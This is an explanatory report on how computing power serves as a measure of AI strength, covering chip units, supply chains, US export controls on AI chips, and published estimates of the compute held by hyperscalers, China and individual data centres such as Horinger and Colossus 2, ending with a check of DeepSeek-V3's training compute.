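# Compute as a Measure of AI Power, and Whether Money Alone Can Buy It

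## Why computing power is used to measure AI power

Compute, short for computing power, is the calculating capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word refers both to a stock of specialised chips and to the amount of calculation they do. Governments, investors and researchers often treat compute as a measure of a company's or country's strength in AI, partly because AI systems have tended to improve as developers put more compute into them, and partly because outsiders can count chips but not ideas.

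If compute is power in AI and chips are for sale, a rich enough buyer should be able to buy as much power as it likes, unless chips run short or a government intervenes. Both happen, and they affect some buyers far more than others.

### Chips and units

Most current AI uses neural networks, which are in effect very large tables of numbers called weights. Running a network means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of these sums at once, while an ordinary computer processor does relatively few. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and developers link thousands of them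 in data centres.

The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a model processes a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusts its weights until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a person's question or to carry out an agent's task. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference can take most of the total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites estimates that inference made up 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and 80 to 90% of machine learning workloads according to Nvidia and Amazon. Those figures are old, and they describe large cloud companies rather than AI laboratories. Still, a count of a country's chips measures its capacity to use AI as well as its capacity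 to build it.

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so the paper assumes 30% of it. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and a cluster of 20,000 would need about 39 days.

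US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from making the same chip look twice as fast by quoting a shorter number format, since halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. At 16 bits, the H100's 990 trillion operations per second give 990 × 16, again about 15,800.

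To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated speed. They can do this in more than one way because chips differ in which number formats they run fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, so each TPU counted as about 2.5 H100s.

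All of these units measure only speed of calculation. A chip also needs memory to hold the model and fast links to other chips, and for inference those can matter as much as speed. By an Epoch AI index that takes them into account, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute alone. The units also don't account for a chip's age. Epoch AI estimates that the median leading chip is last used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) about 3.9 years after its release, so a large stock of old chips is less useful for training than its total compute suggests.

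### From a share of chips to a share of influence

The case for reading compute as power runs roughly as follows.

1. A developer with more compute can carry out larger training runs, try more experiments and run more copies of its finished models.
2. Larger runs and more experiments lead to more capable models, and more running copies reach more users and bring in more revenue.
3. Capability and revenue give a company, or the country that hosts it, influence over how AI develops and who benefits.
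4. So an actor's share of the world's compute indicates its share of influence over AI.

More chips allow larger training runs, which is almost a matter of arithmetic, as the GPT-4 example shows. The later claims in the argument are empirical and could be false or only partly true.

The link from compute to capability has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relations between the compute that goes into a model and the model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Sastry and colleagues describe the relation as a power law, which in its simplest form is

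error ≈ *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data. Developers have acted on the finding. The compute behind notable AI models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which over the same period comes to a factor of somewhere between 40 and 90. The rest had to come mainly from bigger clusters and bigger budgets.

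Under a power law, however, a large difference in compute can produce only a small difference in error. If *b* is 0.05, a developer with half its rival's compute ends up with an error only about 3.5% higher. Whether that gap matters depends on what the models can do at each level of error, and the laws are much less useful for predicting this. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on particular tasks can jump suddenly and is hard to predict. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. A developer with half the compute therefore does not necessarily have half the capability, and its share of chips is at best a rough guide to how it ranks against its rivals.

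Sastry and colleagues respond to the point about algorithms by arguing that better methods let everyone match earlier capabilities with less compute, but the developers with the most compute can use the same methods. Those developers will stay ahead as long as more compute keeps producing better models. This argument supports using compute to measure who leads, but gives much less support for using it to measure who can do something dangerous or valuable. For example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

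The link between compute and revenue is at least visible in how AI companies charge and spend. Many charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so a customer's bill rises with the inference compute they use. Chips and computing time make up 54 to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown. That much spending shows that the companies believe compute brings in revenue, but not that every buyer with the same chips would earn the same amount, since customers pay for good models and having chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

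The last step, from capability and revenue to influence, is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of influence. The phrase "an actor's share" is also ambiguous, since many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so one firm owns the chip and another uses it. Counting chips by owner can rank companies quite differently from counting them by user, and it is unclear from the argument above whether ownership or use should count as power.

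### Four properties of compute

Whether compute matters and whether anyone can measure it are separate questions. On the second, Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties which the other ingredients of AI lack, at least in the same degree. Their ratings:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made by few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
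| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Large amounts of compute can be detected because they need space and power. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The data centre can cover several football fields, and building it requires permits and a deal with the power company. An algorithm fits on a memory stick and leaves no such trace. But an observer who finds a data centre still doesn't know what goes on inside, since most large ones hold ordinary servers. A determined owner could also build one underground, at extra cost.

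Excludability means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. A chip busy with one user's work also cannot do another's. But once data and algorithms are public, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can take them back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Compute can be quantified because chips can be counted and have published specifications. Talent differs most from compute in this respect. Citation counts are about the best available measure of a scientist, but they vary from field to field and favour older researchers.

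The remaining property is that the same few companies make almost all advanced AI chips, whereas data comes from many sources and skilled researchers work in many countries.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. They also rate convenience, and something easy to count can still be a poor guide to what one wants to know. The authors concede that focusing on deep learning, a branch of AI that needs unusually large amounts of compute, tilts their analysis towards compute. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

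### Who makes the chips

The chip supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make nearly all leading AI chips from other companies' designs, mostly in Taiwan. Designing a new chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

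Each package holds a processor and, beside it, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory that are the most expensive part of the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor. Epoch AI judges that HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these firms expands, so Nvidia depends on all of them to fill an order.

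Nvidia, an American company, is by far the largest designer of AI chips. At the end of 2025 it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, which designs chips mainly for its own data centres, came second. Huawei, which US controls have cut off from TSMC, had roughly 6% of the chips in 2025, made through a separate Chinese supply chain.

Most finished chips end up with a few very large data centre companies, the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate chip rental outside China. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that by March 2024 almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had made deals with American cloud providers. These start-ups included Mistral, which had presented itself as a French and European champion. Epoch AI estimates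 from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

Because the supply chain is so narrow, governments can monitor or block the flow of chips at a few points. Sastry and colleagues favour doing so for some purposes, but they also warn of dangers. If cloud companies must report what their customers compute, the reports may expose private information and trade secrets, and a central store of them would attract spies. Hackers might find a switch meant to let regulators disable chips remotely. Control over large amounts of compute is also an economic and political resource, which officials could abuse and powerful companies could try to capture. Sastry and colleagues' main safeguard is to exempt small users. That looks workable for now, because they estimate that high-end AI chips for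 data centres were less than 1% of all advanced chips made in 2022. It would get harder if people learned to train strong models on linked gaming chips.

### How an export control works

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain mainly through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, with the stated aim of keeping China from using advanced chips for weapons, military modernisation and surveillance.

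Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to buy a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes performance thresholds, and the chip's TPP is one of the figures that determine whether it is controlled. If it is, the seller needs an export licence. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials start from a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and from a presumption of approval for most other places where a licence is required. The stricter treatment also applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so the buyer can't avoid it by purchasing through a subsidiary in another country.

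A chip made in Taiwan can need American permission because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Chipmakers everywhere depend on such equipment, so the rule applies to TSMC's factories. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations, which need licences for goods that others in the same country may be able to buy without one.

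US export rules for AI chips have changed direction several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled advanced AI chips for China as a class on 7 October 2022. A year later it redrew the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, came under a licence requirement in April 2025 and was approved for sale that August. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case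 review. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence for chips bound for any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

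### Two meanings of "unlimited"

A buyer's access to compute can be called unlimited in two senses. It can mean that no government limits how many chips the buyer may own or rent, or that factories and power grids can supply whatever it orders. People tend to treat these as the same, but a buyer can easily be free of legal limits and still face physical ones, or the reverse.

An American hyperscaler that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, impose reporting or testing duties on very large training runs, but these duties do not limit the size of the runs. The hyperscaler still has to wait for chips, however. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders, and according to Epoch AI's 2026 overview, the leaders of most major AI companies still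 want more chips than they can get.

The January 2026 rule caps the number of H200s that Chinese buyers can get. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and the seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order. The cap therefore depends partly on supply, because when chips are scarcer, Chinese buyers may legally buy fewer of them, whatever they offer to pay.

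Money can slowly raise the supply cap by paying for new factories and power plants, and a high enough bid may move a buyer up the queue. It can't raise a legal cap unless the government that sets the cap accepts payment. In August 2025, for example, the US government approved sales of the H20 chip to China on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds.

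## Counting the world's AI chips

There is no public register of AI chips. Nvidia and its competitors report their sales in dollars, cloud companies rarely disclose what they own, and AI developers say little about what they rent. Published shares of the world's compute are therefore estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, whose researchers use company accounts, analysts' reports, customs records and satellite images. The group keeps separate databases of chips sold, their owners, the countries they went to and the developers that use them. An error in the sales figures carries over into the figures for owners and users.

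### From revenue to chips

Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate how many chips a company has sold by splitting its reported revenue between chip models and dividing each model's share by an estimated price.

Estimating chip numbers from revenue works best for Nvidia, which reports its data centre revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. You et al. treat 95 to 99% of such revenue as hardware sales and divide it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors. They take chip prices from press and analysts' reports, where the price of an H100 ranges from about $20,000 to $40,000.

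They could check one result against a public statement. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. From the accounts, the researchers get Hopper revenue of about $126 billion, so the count depends on the price:

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 ≈ 5.0 million chips

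The higher price roughly reproduces Huang's number of chips, and the lower one is Huang's own average price. The two prices can't both be right unless Huang rounded heavily or some of the $126 billion came from servers and lesser chips. Hopper prices are probably the best documented, but there is still a gap of about 20%.

Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesswork because Google doesn't disclose how many it has. It buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom chips made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. To estimate the price per chip, You and colleagues add up the cost of the processor, memory and packaging, then allow for Broadcom's profit. If a TPU v7 costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500, close to their median estimate of $12,000.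 One research firm estimated $8,000 for the same chip, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

For Amazon and Huawei, the researchers don't start from revenue. Two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The researchers assume this is roughly half of the total, so they estimate 2.5 million. The campus figure comes partly from satellite images, so the estimate of Amazon's "sales" is not independent of the site measurements described below. For Huawei, they choose between other people's estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. They use SemiAnalysis's estimate because its work is more detailed.

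To express their uncertainty, the researchers run most of these calculations thousands of times, each time drawing prices and market shares at random from ranges they find plausible. They report the median and the middle 90% of results, a range that reflects only the uncertainties they thought to include.

The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster rate, but it measures the total stock rather than new sales, and its data start in 2022, so they include the surge of 2023.

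### Owners, countries and users

Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates, which through 2024 give Microsoft about 21% of all Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then checks the shares against the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share to 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI building boom, which seemed wrong.

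They also correct for discounts. If buyers that make up half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average price suggests, by a factor of

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes enough data to allow a separate test of the method. The researchers estimate from its power capacity and earlier chip counts that it was running 497,000 chips at the end of 2025. If CoreWeave's chips rented for $2 to $3 an hour and were busy 80% of the time, they would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This match supports the method, though few owners disclose as much as CoreWeave does.

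Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the rest belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies and to national AI projects, for which nobody has published a full breakdown.

American hyperscalers often build abroad, so a company's nationality isn't enough to determine where its chips are. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI used customs records to locate chips and added China's domestic production. Their database, introduced on 27 October 2026, is the source of the 72% share for the United States and the 10% share for China. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence. Some hyperscaler chips are outside the United States, and many chips inside it belong to other companies.

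Customs records depend on what shippers declare. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Analysts can find a gap like this by comparing the two countries' records, but they can't detect shipments missing from both.

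Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the newest of the databases, tracks who runs software on the chips. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so Epoch AI estimates their use from rental deals, the power capacity of data centres and spending. At $2 an hour, the H100 rate in the CoreWeave test, $1 billion a year pays for about 57,000 H100s running around the clock, but at $3 it pays for only 38,000, and outsiders seldom know what price a developer pays. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents out many of its own.

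SpaceXAI owns the chips in the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. A ranking by ownership counts none of them as Anthropic's.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

You can't tell from sales figures what is in a particular building, so Epoch AI also estimates compute site by site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, mostly from satellite images.

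The method relies on heat. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a modern AI data centre produces so much that most of its cooling equipment has to sit on the roof or outside the walls. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates the size of a unit and its fans to the heat it can remove. An analyst counts the units in an image, measures their fans and calculates

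IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to servers and networking equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power in total. The researchers looked for signs that these were running and saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in the images where fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four were in operation by August 2026.

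A building may hold fewer servers than it has room for. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, therefore applies the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%. This lowers the estimate for all four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW. The three running buildings account for 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye infer which chips went into each building from Huawei's sales about four months before it opened. They estimate 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. A 910C has 0.76 times the rated speed of an H100, so the 910Cs come to 105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e. Adding the 910Bs brings the total to about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

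Colossus 2 is easier to measure because SpaceX disclosed its processors in its filing to go public. The filing describes two clusters of 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, those 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100e, in line with Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest stage in operation | August 2026 | June 2026 |
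| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Chips | About 113,000 Huawei Ascend | About 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Compute per megawatt | About 480 H100e | About 1,180 H100e |

Horinger therefore has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, or 3 to 13% counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, which together explain the 14-fold difference. Huawei could close the gap in power with more buildings and electricity, which China has in abundance, but the gap in compute per megawatt depends on its chips.

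The comparison per megawatt is approximate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW at another large Inner Mongolia site that also seems to use the 910C. That is about 560 H100e per megawatt, 17% more than at Horinger. Horinger's few 910Bs can't explain much of the difference, so most of it probably comes from assumptions about how each site is equipped and filled.

The published costs, $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, warrant even more caution. Epoch AI applies the same rate, $38 billion per gigawatt, to data centres everywhere. Compute therefore appears to cost two and a half times as much in China only because Horinger has less compute per megawatt than Colossus 2.

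The cooling model has done well where researchers could check it. For seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, it gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. Where the only check was another estimate, the model's results were between 77 and 118% of that estimate, although the researchers had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers.

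### How much compute China has

The most detailed public estimate of China's total appeared in two 2026 articles in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. In the first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply by how Chinese companies had obtained it.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
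| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chips rented abroad are the largest item, and Zakaria calls them "the mother of all uncertainties". He combined the plausible sizes of known projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for projects nobody has found. Without rented chips, the total falls to 1.8 million.

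Other totals differ mainly because they include different items. Epoch AI's ownership data contain about 400,000 H100e of legally bought Nvidia chips and 710,000 H100e of Huawei chips through 2025, or roughly 1.1 million in all. The data exclude smuggled and rented chips, and about 200,000 H100e that Zakaria attributes to Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100e before counting rented chips.

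Inner Mongolia had 277 exaFLOP/s of AI compute in May 2026, about 17% of China's total, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). (An exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second.) That implies a national total of about 1,630 exaFLOP/s, which is 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers and half as much if it refers to 8-bit ones. It probably refers to 16-bit numbers, because Trivium likens Inner Mongolia's share to Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis. Colossus 1 had around 270,000 H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 277 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits is 280,000 H100e. The official Chinese total would then be not far from Zakaria's 1.8 million without rentals.

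The second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, began with the work that Chinese chips do. Corvino estimated how much compute it takes to serve chatbots, business software, surveillance, recommendations and other uses, and then how much Chinese developers spend on training. The steps are:

1. Inference keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so inference needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
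3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip is available for about 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. That makes about 558,000 H100e in service. If only 20% of China's whole stock is at work at any moment, the stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and compared results afterwards. (Corvino's article rounds Zakaria's figure to 2.7 million.) The match is less impressive than it looks, because the last step multiplies the earlier result by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Using 10% instead gives 5.6 million, and using 30% gives 1.9 million.

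Corvino also seems to make a mistake in that step, defining the 20% as the share of all chips in use at any given moment but applying it to 558,000 H100e that already include idle chips. Averaged over the year, training keeps about 34,000 H100e busy, and inference brings the total to 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total. This is below even the low end of Zakaria's range, so the demand estimate only weakly supports the supply estimate. The supply estimate has better evidence, at least for the chips that companies bought legally or made in China.

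### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

All of these totals are in H100e, so they depend on how each chip is converted to that unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, while some of the group's other reports use total processing performance (TPP). The two methods agree for most chips but differ for those that can't run 8-bit numbers any faster than 16-bit ones. Zakaria counts 3,000 of AMD's MI250X chips as 582 H100e, or 0.19 each, by comparing their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. By TPP, each would count for 0.39, about twice as much, though China has too few MI250Xs for the difference to matter.

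Memory makes a bigger difference. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, has high memory bandwidth, meaning it can read its memory quickly. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s, which Zakaria converts to only 224,000 H100e. But Zakaria also considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, or running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, China's legally bought stock would rise from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100e.

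Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this problem. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew 2.6-fold. This means the average H100e in the world's stock could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A buyer with mostly old chips may therefore be further behind in running agents than its H100e total suggests.

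Rated speed also comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by this measure, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that the ratings may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips or software fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, Horinger has less than 7% of the useful compute of Colossus 2.

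Adding up chips in H100e also assumes that many slow chips can replace a few fast ones. Huang has argued something similar about China, saying that AI work runs in parallel, so Chinese developers can simply use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single total is an incomplete measure. Slower chips need more power and more links between them to do the same work, and a sum of rated speeds includes neither.

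### Two forecasts against later counts

The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12% in mid-2026. Later counts fall on both sides of that figure. The customs records give about 10%. Zakaria's count of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the 20 million that ChinaTalk assumes for the world, or 9% if rented chips are excluded from China's total. The forecast was about right, but the counts are too far apart to show whether it was slightly high or low.

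In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the forecast practically ignored China's own chip production. A defender replied that the forecast covered domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips and still put China well behind in 2027. They added that Huawei's new system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. Multiplying these figures gives the United States an eight- to tenfold advantage in new compute. The customs count since 2022 gives a ratio of 72 to 10, or about sevenfold. Chinese companies also buy foreign chips, so the real advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the defender's figures imply.

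*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected the size of the largest single system. If trends continued, it would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP per second at 16 bits in 2030 and need 9 gigawatts of power. That is about 20 million H100e, or 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in June 2026. To reach that size during 2030, the capacity of the largest system would have to double every 10 to 13 months. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the projection requires.

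The same study put the United States' share of AI supercomputer performance at 75% and China's at 15%. Those 2025 figures were shares of the supercomputers in the researchers' dataset, while the customs count is meant to cover all AI chips, so the later 10% is not evidence of a decline.

### Small sites, secret purchases and hidden users

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. More than half is probably at sites outside the database. Sites below 100 MW get little news coverage and could together hold a lot of compute. Some large sites are also hard to assess from overhead images. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious outdoor fans, yet a single building can house tens of thousands of chips.

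A smuggled Nvidia chip is counted in the world total because it is still in Nvidia's revenue, but it is attributed to the wrong owner or country. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of compute were smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock, enough to make a large difference to China's total but almost none to the hyperscalers'.

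Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. A count based on sales therefore includes chips that are not yet in use, while a count based on satellite images can lag behind purchases.

The hardest thing to find out from public evidence is what the chips are doing. An analyst can tell from a satellite image that the fans are turning, but not whether the servers are training a model or answering questions, or who the customer is. The contracts that would show this are often secret. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say.

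## DeepSeek and how closely capability follows compute

A count of chips measures AI power only if capability follows compute. The best-known challenge came in December 2024 from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 did about as well on the company's own tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, which people often cite as evidence that chips matter less than American companies assume.

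### The size and cost of the training run

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP.

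V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in many small sub-networks and a routing step picks a few of them each time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training run used about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. If V3 had used every parameter for every token, the run would have needed 18 times as much compute as it did.

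DeepSeek also reported how long the chips ran, which allows a check. This stage took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Dividing the FLOP by the time gives

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip

The H800 has the same rated speed as the H100, so this is 17% of its peak on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work, or 35% of its peak on 16-bit numbers. Both are believable for a large cluster. A run ten times larger in the same number of hours would have required each chip to exceed its maximum speed. But DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours, so a false pair of figures could pass the same check.

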